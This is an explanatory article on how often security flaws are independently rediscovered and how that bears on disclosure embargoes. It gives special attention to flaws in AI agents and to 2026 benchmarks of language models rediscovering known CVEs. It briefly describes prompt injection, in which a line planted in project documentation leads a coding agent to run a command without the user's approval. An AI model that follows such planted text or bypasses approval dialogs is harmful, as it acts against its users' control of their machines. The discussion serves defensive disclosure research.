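# Vulnerability rediscovery rates and the disclosure of flaws in AI agents

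## What rediscovery is and why disclosure depends on it

Vulnerability rediscovery occurs when someone independently finds a security flaw that someone else has already found. A well-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that it went unnoticed for years before Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other in 2014. How often and how quickly flaws are rediscovered matters to anyone deciding what to do about one they have found.

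Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain line of text in a project's documentation makes a coding agent run a command on the user's computer without asking permission. The researcher must decide when to tell the company that makes the agent, when to tell the public, and how much of the working attack to disclose. These decisions depend partly on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw, which the researcher cannot observe.

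*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) records how one group made these choices after finding weaknesses in systems that AI agents use to buy and sell things. The group notified CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google on July 6, 2026, and promised to withhold full details for 90 days, until October 4. In the meantime it published a preprint that describes the attacks but leaves out the exact code locations and working exploits. Google's reward programme declined the reports about its payment protocol, and the other two vendors had not yet responded.

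### Agents, flaws and the machinery of disclosure

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, browsing or editing files. That software, called the harness, includes the agent's tools, its permissions, the dialogs that ask the user for approval, and the sandbox that limits what a command can reach. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the part that calls the model, handles the model's tool requests and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the company's coding product, Claude Code, as an example of a harness, and uses "an agent" to mean the harness and the model working together.

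A flaw here means any weakness an attacker can use, whether in the harness or in the model's behaviour. If the approval dialog fails to appear for a certain kind of command, the harness has an ordinary software bug that a programmer can fix. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, and the agent follows that text as if its user had written it. The fault is then in the model's behaviour, but the harness may still limit the damage. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as enforcing permission boundaries between the model and outside systems. The researcher's hypothetical flaw involves both parts, because the model follows the planted line and the harness lets the command through.

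(Usage varies here. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That takes in many failures that no attacker could exploit, and it leaves out bugs in the harness.)

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, often a short program. A proof of concept demonstrates that the attack works, and a reproducer triggers the bug so that a developer can study it. Knowing that a flaw exists is much less than having an exploit for it, though how much work remains depends on the reader's skill and tools.

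Most publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities get a CVE, a public identifier attached to a short record. The record describes the flaw and lists relevant references, according to *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024). Large vendors such as Microsoft and Google issue identifiers for their own products. If a vendor ignores a report, the researcher can still get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish the flaw, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Weaknesses in a model's behaviour fit this system less well. Existing disclosure arrangements lack precedents for many cases specific to machine learning, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026).

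Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw privately first and publishing it later, usually by a fixed deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contrasts it with two older practices. Under direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor negotiated in private, possibly without notifying anyone else. Under full disclosure, the finder published the flaw, sometimes without warning the vendor. Coordinated disclosure is now the normal practice, often with an intermediary to help the finder and vendor. Its deadlines have recently been getting shorter.

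Machine-learning researchers had a different disclosure custom. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm" among those who study attacks on learning algorithms, who tended to publish without first warning anyone who developed or used the algorithm. A person who finds a flaw in an agent may have trained in security or machine learning.

An embargo is the period in which people keep a reported flaw from the public. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has shaped much of this practice, defines it as an informal agreement among the participants in a case not to publish until a future time. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the embargo is a courtesy from the reporter to the vendor unless the parties have signed something binding, and the reporter's own policy may override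 the vendor's wish for more time.

### When secrecy protects users and when it does not

Secrecy protects users if nobody else will find the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Publishing early would give attackers a method before users had a fix to install, which is the reason Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, gives for its embargoes. As long as nobody else finds the flaw, a longer embargo does users little harm and gives the vendor time to write and test a proper fix.

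If others will find the flaw soon, attackers can get it without the researcher's help, and silence mainly keeps it from users. A user who knew that a coding agent could run commands unasked might switch it off, take away its access to passwords, or stop using it on strangers' code, but an embargo keeps users from knowing they should. Herr and colleagues make the same point about governments that keep flaws for their own use, arguing that the risk of staying silent rises with the likelihood that another party will find the flaw.

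Both arguments are sound, and the disagreement is mostly about the facts of a given case. One is the rate of rediscovery. Another is what users could do with a warning, because a warning nobody can act on has little value however fast knowledge of the flaw is spreading. A third is how many new attackers publication would create. Rediscovery by one criminal group is bad, but much less so than every low-skilled attacker having the method at once, so publication has a downside even when the rate of rediscovery is high.

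The Linux kernel's developers have gone furthest in acting on the likelihood of rediscovery. Under the rule on their documentation's *Security bugs* page, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug must treat it as already public. The stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The developers still ask reporters not to publicly post a reproducer, the means of triggering the bug. Reporters should instead mention that they have one, and the maintainers may ask for it in private.

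In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argued for keeping some coordination. He reasoned that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it becomes more important that everyone patches at the same time. His argument concerns the timing of fixes more than the secrecy of flaws, and he said it applies only to the extent that one worries about opportunistic attacks by people with little skill. It is still an objection to the idea that fast rediscovery makes all coordination pointless.

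### Duplicate reports, hostile finders and publication

People use "rediscovery" and "collision" loosely for several different events. Herr and colleagues reserve "bug collision" for cases where a flaw known to a single party then becomes public. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation counts a collision when someone independently finds a flaw and discloses it within a given period. For decisions about disclosure, it helps to distinguish three events.

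Another honest finder may report the same flaw to the vendor. According to CERT/CC's guidance, a duplicate report is usually not a big deal if both reporters are cooperating. But a second finder suggests that a third is possible, so CERT/CC advises the vendor to check that the second report is independent, and then to reconsider the embargo and think about moving faster. Herr and colleagues count two parties as independent even if they used the same widely available tool, reasoning that malicious parties are likely to use it too. By that standard, two people who find the same flaw by asking the same AI model the same question are independent finders.

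A hostile finder, someone who will use or sell the flaw, may obtain it. An embargo is meant to prevent this, and it is the hardest event to detect because nobody files a report and the vendor may learn of it only when attacks begin. The hostile finder may search independently or steal somebody's notes, but only independent search counts as rediscovery. Either can happen before the honest researcher starts looking. Joos (2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, which show that attackers had used about 23% of flaws with confirmed exploitation on or before the day of disclosure. Exploited flaws are a small minority of all flaws, so this figure does not show how often a typical embargo fails.

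The flaw may also become public through a leak, a blog post or a second researcher who prefers to publish, and attackers and users then learn of it at the same time. Publicity and attacks often occur together, but not always, and CERT/CC tracks them separately. In the state it labels *VFdpxA*, the vendor has a fix ready but no user has it yet, and attacks are already under way although the public doesn't know about the flaw. An embargo is not viable in that state. CERT/CC advises that either evidence of attacks or early publication makes an embargo "effectively moot", and that everyone involved should be ready to end it immediately and publish whatever advice they have.

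The best-known measurements of rediscovery count different events. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in bug records for Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. The RAND researchers checked how many of the flaws behind 207 exploits developed by a private group later became public. Neither study observed hostile finders directly. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, noted that critics of government secrecy want to know how often adversaries find the same flaws in secret, while the RAND study measured how often flaws became public. Clary added that the public rate could overstate the secret one if rival intelligence agencies search in different places. The public rate also doesn't account for flaws that adversaries obtain by theft.

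### From a percentage to a hazard rate

A rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that someone finds again within a stated period. The rate can't be interpreted without that period. Ablon warned in slides for a 2017 talk at the Black Hat security conference that the choice of interval can significantly change the percentage. Someone weighing a 90-day embargo therefore needs a way to convert a rate measured over 30 days or a year to 90 days.

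The usual tool is the hazard rate, written λ (lambda). It is the chance per day that someone finds a flaw which nobody has yet found again. If λ stays the same every day, the chance that the flaw survives T days without a second finder is exp(−λT), and the chance of rediscovery within T days is the remainder:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Running this backwards turns a measured share p over t days into a hazard rate:

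λ = −ln(1 − p)/t

Suppose people rediscover 10% of some class of flaws within 30 days. Then λ = −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per day, which is roughly a 1 in 285 chance each day. Over 90 days the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.0035 × 90), or 27%. Tripling the 10% would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts some flaws again after they have already been rediscovered. Multiplying the monthly chances that a flaw is not rediscovered gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which also leaves a 27% chance of rediscovery.

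The table applies the formulas to other starting values.

| Share found again in 30 days | λ per day | Within 7 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.2% | 3% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.0017 | 1.2% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.0035 | 2.4% | 27% | 72% |
| 20% | 0.0074 | 5.1% | 49% | 93% |
| 30% | 0.0119 | 8.0% | 66% | 99% |

Each event has its own hazard rate. A λ computed from duplicate reports is the rate at which people report a flaw that someone has already reported. Using it to estimate the rate at which hostile finders discover the flaw requires a further assumption about who else is looking.

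The constant hazard is a simplification that does not fit the Android records. In those records, 13.9% of flaws had a duplicate report within one month. With a constant hazard, that would rise to 36% after three months and 84% after a year, but Herr and colleagues found 21.6% after six months and 21.9% after a year. One likely reason is that flaws differ in difficulty. People rediscover the easy ones quickly, so the average hazard falls as the harder ones remain. Another reason is that hardly anyone reports a flaw again once its patch is public, so the records omit rediscoveries that might have happened had the flaw stayed open. The real curve for an unpatched flaw probably lies between the Android figures and the constant-hazard formula, but the data are not enough to determine where.

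The RAND results depart from a constant hazard in the opposite direction. Clary reports that 5.7% of flaws became public within a year and less than 1% within the first 90 days, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the yearly figure would give about 1.4% at 90 days. The formula can therefore err in either direction, and the error grows with the gap between the period measured and the period needed. For a researcher planning a 90-day embargo, a 90-day measurement is better than a 30-day or one-year figure converted with the formula.

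## Base rates from the years when people did the searching

The best-known measurements of rediscovery come from records that end in 2017, when people did nearly all the searching, sometimes with fuzzers (programs that feed software junk input until it crashes). AI models now search as well, so these measurements describe past conditions. But an estimate for an agent flaw still has to start from some measured rate, and these are the usual candidates. The headline rates range from under 1% to more than 20%, mostly because they are based on counts of different things.

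### Whether finding flaws helps at all

People first wanted a rediscovery rate in order to settle whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) considers a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw in a widely used program. If the researcher tells the vendor, a fix and a public description come out together, and attackers go after everyone who has not installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If a criminal finds it, a period of quiet exploitation costs C_priv, and then somebody notices, the vendor publishes a fix, and the public attacks follow anyway. With p_r as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

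p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This is a demanding condition. p_r has to exceed 50% if quiet exploitation does as much damage as the public attacks, and 91% if it does a tenth as much. Rescorla expected quiet exploitation to do less damage, but made the model more favourable to disclosure by assuming that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is a criminal. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 paper on Chromium and Firefox, drops that assumption, so the value of a report depends on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it.

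Rescorla estimated p_r without observing any rediscoveries. The estimate assumes that all flaws remaining in a program are equally likely to be found next. The chance of finding a particular flaw is then at most the number of flaws people find over the program's life divided by the number it contains. If searching depletes the supply of flaws, the rate of new finds should decay as exp(−t/θ), and the chance of finding a given flaw in the next Δt is 1 − exp(−Δt/θ), which is the constant-hazard formula with λ = 1/θ. If the rate does not decay, the supply is effectively endless and the chance of finding any particular flaw is very small.

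Rescorla looked for a decline over time in the rate at which flaws were found, using 1,391 flaws from a government index of vulnerabilities for the main analysis. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no clear decline in new finds as they aged. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. The fitted curves hardly constrain p_r, the probability of rediscovery. The 1999 fit gives a yearly chance of about 34% and the 1997 fit about 6%, and the standard error on the 1997 fit is larger than the estimate itself.

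The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla conceded that if people always found flaws in the same order, another researcher would soon find any flaw that the first one didn't disclose. Cramer (2004), writing on the security mailing list Bugtraq, objected that the low p_r came from comparing a small number of discovered bugs with a huge total, which ignores how people actually discover vulnerabilities. On another list, Thor Lancelot Simon said he knew from long experience that the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was "an open question which hasn't received enough study".

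In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited more than one party. There were 14, or 7.69% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 182. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

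The 14 cases are good evidence that p_r is not negligible, but they don't set an upper bound on it. The count misses criminals who find a flaw, since they don't ask Microsoft for credit, and honest finders who don't report a flaw because a patch is already out. Ozment acknowledged that the count could also be too high, because two credited parties may have worked together. A hazard rate can't be derived from the 7.69% because the time between first report and patch differed from flaw to flaw.

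Ozment also tested whether the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. In 2006, he and Stuart Schechter reworked the analysis with more data and found that depletion started later and proceeded more slowly than the 2005 paper had predicted. This is some evidence against an endless supply of flaws, but p_r could still be low if the supply shrinks slowly.

Herr and colleagues collected a few other estimates that circulated before 2017. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner calculated a mean rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chrome, in a small part of a paper about whether bounties cost less than hiring staff. In 2015, Moussouris and Siegel got 9% for immature software and under 1% for hardened software, but they used a simulation, and no formal paper describes its method. The "1% to 9%" range that people quoted for years came from these estimates.

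### RAND's private arsenal

Ablon and Andy Bogart had the working files of the private group behind RAND's 207 exploits, a much rarer source. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The files cover 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 exploits, which BUSBY withheld because of current operations.

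Three analysts spent a week extracting dates and technical details from the code and its documentation. They dated an exploit's "birth" to the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting. Each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for distinctive function names and strings, to see whether anyone else had found it. They counted an exploit as "dead" if anyone had publicly described the bug, even without mentioning security. BUSBY let the analysts test only a few of the exploits.

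They sorted the 207 like this:

| Status | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still unknown to the public, in current software | 66 |
| Still unknown, in software that nobody maintains | 13 |
| Found by others and patched | 69 |
| Discussed in public by others, but not as a security flaw | 6 |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Removed by an unrelated rewrite of the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Others had found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a stockpile after 90 days, 5.76% after a year and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). The median was about five years, and a quarter lasted less than 18 months. The type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit and whether the source code was open made no statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, but so few exploits in each category had expired that only a large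 difference would have been detectable.

### Why one hazard rate does not fit RAND's figures

These numbers give different values of λ, so either the hazard isn't constant, the numbers don't all describe the same thing, or both. The last row below comes from a table in RAND's appendix that tracks 127 exploits from the day BUSBY found each flaw.

| RAND figure | λ per year | Implied share found in a year | Implied average life |
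|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87% in 90 days | 0.035 | 3.5% | 28 years |
| 5.76% in a year | 0.059 | 5.8% | 17 years |
| 40% over 14 years | 0.036 | 3.6% | 27 years |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | 13.5% | 6.9 years |
| 21% found in the first year after discovery | 0.24 | 21% | 4.2 years |

The same files support a yearly rate of 3.5% or 21%, depending on which of RAND's calculations one uses.

Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.76% by dividing the 14 years into one-year windows, working out what share of the stockpile died in each window, and taking the median of those shares. The figure does not track flaws from the day BUSBY found them, because the stockpile in any window mixed new flaws with old ones. The stockpile also included flaws that a code rewrite had already removed and flaws of unknown status, which made the denominator bigger without adding to the deaths.

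The median is also misleading for short windows. Deaths came in clumps, so a larger share of the shorter windows contained none. The median for 30-day windows was zero, which does not mean that a flaw is safe for 30 days. The 90-day median of 0.87% is distorted in the same way, though less, and its standard deviation is 5.3 percentage points. The hazard seems to rise over time when the 90-day and one-year figures are compared, largely because both are medians.

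The 40% is 83 of the 207 exploits. BUSBY acquired them throughout the 14-year period, so most had been at risk for far less time than that. The 83 include eight that BUSBY disclosed itself, and leaving those eight out of the 83 lowers the share to 36%.

Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life from a fitted curve, because about half of the 127 exploits were still alive when the data ended. The curve assumes a constant hazard of 0.145 a year, which they chose because the estimated hazard showed no clear trend within a wide margin of error. They noted that the curve tends to overstate survival in the first two years, and their appendix table shows by how much. Other people found 26 of the 127 flaws in the first year, or about 20%. Over the next four years they found 10 of the 96 that remained under observation, then 8 of 79, 5 of 62 and 6 of 50, or roughly 10% a year.

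The first-year figure is the relevant one for somebody who has just found a flaw, and it is nearly four times the commonly quoted number. It is probably somewhat high, because RAND left out 58 flaws that were uncertain, had been removed by rewrites, or were in unmaintained software. Most of those presumably went through their first year without being rediscovered. Counting all 58 as not rediscovered in that year lowers the share to 14%, which is still more than double the commonly quoted number.

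### Published objections to the RAND study

The security firm Flashpoint pointed out that a proper analysis needs the dates on which both researchers found the flaw, and that RAND probably had only the first researcher's date. This matters a great deal for short periods. Suppose a second researcher finds a flaw 30 days after BUSBY does, reports it, and gives the vendor 90 days to fix it before publishing. RAND's records would show that the flaw became public after 120 days, but not that someone else had found it after 30. RAND's 90-day figure therefore understates how often someone else found the same flaw within 90 days, and we can't tell by how much without the missing dates.

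BASIC, a think tank, argued that RAND's figure of 5.7% a year looked too low and left out third parties working on the same platforms. It also preferred the median life of 5.07 years to the average, and objected that RAND counted a life from discovery instead of from the day the exploit worked. The starting date has little effect on the results, because the median time from finding a flaw to a working exploit was 22 days, compared with a life of five years. The objection about third parties is stronger, because RAND used the overlap with public discoveries to guess at the overlap with rival states. Ablon and Bogart themselves call this "a weak assumption".

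(Some errors run the other way. An exploit often chains several flaws together, and RAND counted it as dead when any one of them became public. That makes an exploit easier to kill than a single flaw would be.)

Herr and colleagues added that the dataset is small and secret, so outsiders can't check it. Only 127 exploits, about nine a year, have dates usable for studying the timing of rediscovery.

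### The browser and Android records, before and after correction

Herr and colleagues studied rediscovery using vendors' bug records. According to the abstract of their paper's first version, which Schneier (2017) posted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, people rediscovered 12.57% of Chrome flaws within 60 days. CyberScoop reported an overall rate of 15% to 20% a year. The team published a revised version with lower totals in October 2017.

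The error came from relying on the duplicate marks in Chrome's bug tracker, because some of those duplicates were not rediscoveries. Some were repeat reports of the same flaw from ClusterFuzz, a Google fuzzing system that files bug reports automatically, and others were multiple reports from one person. For the revision, Herr and colleagues checked every marked duplicate by hand, kept only pairs from two different parties, and restricted the sample to Chrome's stable release, the version most people use. They also filtered the Firefox records again, which lowered the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14.0%. They dropped a thought experiment about flaws held by the US government, the source of a much-repeated estimate about "one-third of zero-days".

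The revised counts cover flaws of high or critical severity, plus medium ones for OpenSSL:

| Software | Years | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL row deserves little weight. Its two cases do not include Heartbleed, a famous rediscovery, because OpenSSL's page credits only one of the finders. Adding it would raise the count to three. Herr and colleagues also had to tell collaboration from independent discovery by whether the page joined two names with "and" or "&".

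A pair still counts if one finder is Google. In January 2015 Google found a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition code, and 19 days later the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, submitted the same one. Herr and colleagues also count pairs in which Google's ClusterFuzz and an outsider hit the same bug. Including these pairs seems reasonable for measuring how easy a flaw is to find, but it is a poorer guide to how many outsiders know about the flaw, since one of the two finders is the vendor.

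Most rediscovery happened early. In Chrome, people reported more duplicates in the first week than in any later period, and only 10 of the 195 came after six months. The cumulative share of vulnerabilities rediscovered was 6.9% at one month, 9.5% at three months and 10.2% at a year, so about two thirds of the first year's rediscoveries happened in the first month. For Android, the proportion was 64%.

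The Android dates are coarse because Google supplied them sorted by month. The paper lists 5.7% "in less than a month" and then 13.9% at one month. Only 20 of the 77 duplicates arrived in the same month as the original. The 13.9% may therefore include gaps of up to two months, and a 30-day hazard calculated from it could be about double the true value. The paper is also inconsistent about the average gap for Android, giving just under a month and a half in one place and more than two months in another. The three-month share of 20.2% is safer to use.

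Herr and colleagues expected their rates to be underestimates on the whole. The records leave out flaws found by criminals, flaws that a vendor's staff fixed without filing anything, and most of the less severe flaws, which people seem to find again more often. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave the team rediscovery rates from its own programmes of 16.9% for the most severe tier, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third. Some duplicate reports could also have inflated the team's rates, because some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names and some finders weren't fully independent. For example, when well-known researchers published a run of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, others could see that it was a good place to look. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, stressed that the paper's results apply only to its own dataset and that the true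 rate could be much higher, because criminals do not share what they find.

### The two studies in one unit

If the hazard is constant, a 12.57% rediscovery rate over 60 days is equivalent to 56% over a year, roughly ten times RAND's 5.76%. The table shows the same conversion for the other figures.

| Measured share | λ per day | Share in a year at constant λ |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, median one-year window: 5.76% | 0.00016 | 5.8% |
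| RAND, first year after discovery: 21% | 0.00065 | 21% |
| Chrome, July version: 12.57% in 60 days | 0.0022 | 56% |
| Chrome, October version: 9.5% in three months | 0.0011 | 33% |
| Chrome, October version: 10.2% in a year | 0.00029 | 10% |
| Android: 20.2% in three months | 0.0025 | 60% |
| Android: 21.9% in a year | 0.00068 | 22% |

The tenfold gap depends heavily on which rows are compared. Part of it disappears with the correction, since the revised Chrome share at 60 days must lie between 6.9% and 9.5%. More of it disappears if the comparison uses the share of flaws that someone else had found within a year of the first discovery. That share is 14% to 21% for RAND, 10% for Chrome and 22% for Android, so little of the gap remains.

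This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies cover different lengths of time. The browser and Android records effectively end once the patch is out. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that in open-source projects this could be as little as seven days after the first report. RAND could track a flaw for years, because BUSBY never reported most of its flaws and nobody patched them until someone else found them. The 10% for Chrome is thus the share found again before a fix ended the count, and a Chrome flaw left open for a whole year would have been more likely to be found again. How much more likely is unknown. The 56% estimate assumes that people would have kept finding flaws at the early pace, which is unlikely if the easy ones are found first.

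The studies' rediscovery rates do differ over the first 90 days. RAND's first-year hazard implies about 6%, against 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Some of the gap comes from the delay before a second discovery becomes public, and some from how each study identifies a match. A vendor's engineers can compare two reports and check the source code. RAND's analysts had under an hour per flaw to find a public trace, which may not have existed if the second finder stayed silent or the vendor fixed the bug without announcing it.

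The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the flaws themselves. BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into reliable exploits. Its researchers could spend weeks reading code by hand, whereas fuzzers, once set up, find bugs near the surface, sometimes within seconds. RAND found that people in the trade expect the two methods to yield different flaws. The bounty records cover some of the most heavily searched software in the world and include every severe bug that anyone reported, even those that nobody could easily exploit. Herr and colleagues accept that the two samples differ, but they still reject RAND's rates of 6% in a year and under 1% in 90 days as too low.

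### Borrowing one of these rates

The most harmful mistake in planning an embargo would be to scale down a yearly figure. At constant hazard, Chrome's 10.2% in a year becomes 2.6% in 90 days, but the measured share at three months was 9.5%, so the planner would underestimate rediscovery by a factor of almost four. Scaling a short period up to a year overestimates it, as the 56% does.

Whether RAND's 5.76% applies also depends on how long ago the flaw was found. The rate may suit an organisation that reviews a mix of old and new exploits once a year, but a researcher who has just found a flaw faces the higher first-year hazard.

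An average of the two studies' rates describes no actual flaw, so it is better to use the rate from the sample that the flaw more closely resembles. A bug that an ordinary fuzzer found in a popular program in an afternoon is more like the bounty reports, while one that took a skilled person a month of reading is more like BUSBY's sample. Neither sample contains a weakness in a language model's behaviour, so both rates apply to prompt injection only by analogy.

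A base rate also stops applying once there is evidence about the particular flaw. In Chrome, 10.8% of flaws had at least one duplicate, and about 20% of those flaws got another. The second figure was about 30% for Firefox and Android. A duplicate suggests that the flaw is easy to find, so an estimate that stays at 10% after a duplicate report is too low.

The rate also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Herr and colleagues recorded a negligible rate for 2009, when Chrome was new and few researchers were examining it. From 2010 on, the yearly rates for Chrome, Firefox and Android ranged from 4.4% to 23.3%. Chrome's rate will probably be too high for a product that few people examine and too low for one that more people now examine than examined Chrome.

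## What changes when AI models do the searching

AI models could raise rediscovery rates in two ways. They make searching easier, so more people do it, and because many of those people use the same few models, they may notice the same flaws. Several groups have tested this overlap by giving models code with known flaws and counting how many they find. These tests estimate the chance that a single search finds a given flaw. Estimating the chance that someone finds it on a given day also requires knowing how many people are searching, which the tests don't measure.

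### Finding again what another AI found

The security company AISLE publishes a list of flaws that its AI system has discovered. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 CVEs from that list. The flaws come from eight open-source projects, including the download tool curl, the medical-records program OpenEMR and OpenSSL. Five of the models were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other five were small, fast models that OpenAI and Google sell at low prices.

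For each flaw, a model received the project's code from before the fix and the names of one to seven files to examine. Every model made eight passes over each flaw, four of them with a short model-written briefing on what the code does and where outside input enters it. Simecek and colleagues call this briefing "context". The model under test could report up to five problems per pass, and further model calls discarded the weak ones. A larger model then compared the remaining findings with the CVE's details and credited a finding only if it had the right code path, root cause, attack condition and impact.

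The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 in four passes, while the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. Together the ten found 85. With context, 21 flaws turned up in every model's results and 11 in nobody's. The programming language made a large difference:

| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
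| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

C programs have different kinds of flaws, but that doesn't fully explain why fewer models find each one. Among authorization and authentication flaws, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, while only 3.0 found each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues speculate that in web applications the evidence is usually in the file under examination, whereas in the C projects a model has to follow the program's state through many function calls.

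The published totals also give a minimum for how much the models' finds overlapped. With context, the ten models made 514 successful finds. The 21 flaws that every model found account for 210 of these, which leaves 304 spread over the other 63 flaws. However those 304 are distributed, when one model found a flaw, another model picked at random also found it at least 66% of the time.

For most real flaws, 66% is probably too high. The test named the files to examine, which removed most of the search, since the median task covered only 911 lines. The flaws were also on AISLE's list because an AI system had already found them. That selection is appropriate for estimating rediscovery of flaws that researchers find with AI, but it exaggerates how easily models find flaws that people found by hand. The models may have seen the CVEs in training, and no human audited the automated judge. AISLE sells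 systems of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. The main reason the test might understate rediscovery is that it used cheap models and only four passes.

### Conflicting results on one OpenBSD bug

In April 2026, Anthropic described several flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used systems software. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six of these flaws with public fixes and had three other models look for them. For each flaw, each model got the file or files containing it and made three attempts.

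Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the target. GPT-5.5 made five of these finds, Claude Opus made one, and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made none. Four of the six successful attempts found the same FreeBSD flaw, in which the system copies data from an attacker into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits. The other two both found a single flaw in the video software FFmpeg. GPT-5.5 also found another of the six target flaws while working on a different task in the same file, and David and Gervais recorded that find separately.

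In most failed attempts, the model wrote a plausible report about something else in the file. Each search of a file ended with a single finding, so a model that reported the wrong thing could not submit another. AISLE's test allowed five findings per pass and included many easier web-application flaws, which probably explains much of the difference between the two success rates.

The Claude result is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which model produced it. The tables list Claude Opus 4.7, but the methods section gives the identifier "claude-opus-4-20250514". The final digits look like a date in May 2025, which would make it a much older model. The one success in 18 attempts should not count as evidence about Opus 4.7 until someone resolves the discrepancy.

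None of the three models found the OpenBSD flaw, but Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs. Both tests concern the same bug. David and Gervais locate it in the code that handles TCP selective acknowledgments (SACK), which tell a sender which data has arrived. The code failed to reject a range that started too early. Vidoc describes a 27-year-old flaw in SACK handling that also comes from Anthropic's announcement. The programmer Simon Willison traced Anthropic's example to OpenBSD's March 25, 2026 fix for invalid SACK options. That fix is in the code that makes the range comparisons David and Gervais describe.

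The main difference is how much code each model call covered. David and Gervais gave the model a whole file of 4,461 lines. Vidoc had the model divide a file into chunks, then started a separate agent on each. For the FreeBSD flaw, the model made 42 chunks, and the one containing the bug was 58 lines long. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the effect of scope by giving models either the whole file or just the faulty function. The table compares the OpenBSD results.

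| Test | Model | Code per search | Runs that found the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | GPT-5.5 | Whole file | 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | Claude Opus, version unclear | Whole file | 0 of 3 |
| Vidoc Security | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chunks | 3 of 3 |
| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 | Chunks | 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep | Claude Opus 4.6 | One function | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
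| Semgrep | GPT-5.4 | One function | 0 of 8 in full, 8 in part |

Semgrep narrowed the search, and that alone took Opus 4.6 from missing the bug every time to identifying at least two of its three elements every time. Scope does not explain everything, since GPT-5.4 had no success in Vidoc's chunked runs. Vidoc sells a security product, counted an equivalent root cause as a success and did not count false alarms, but its results are reasonably consistent with Semgrep's.

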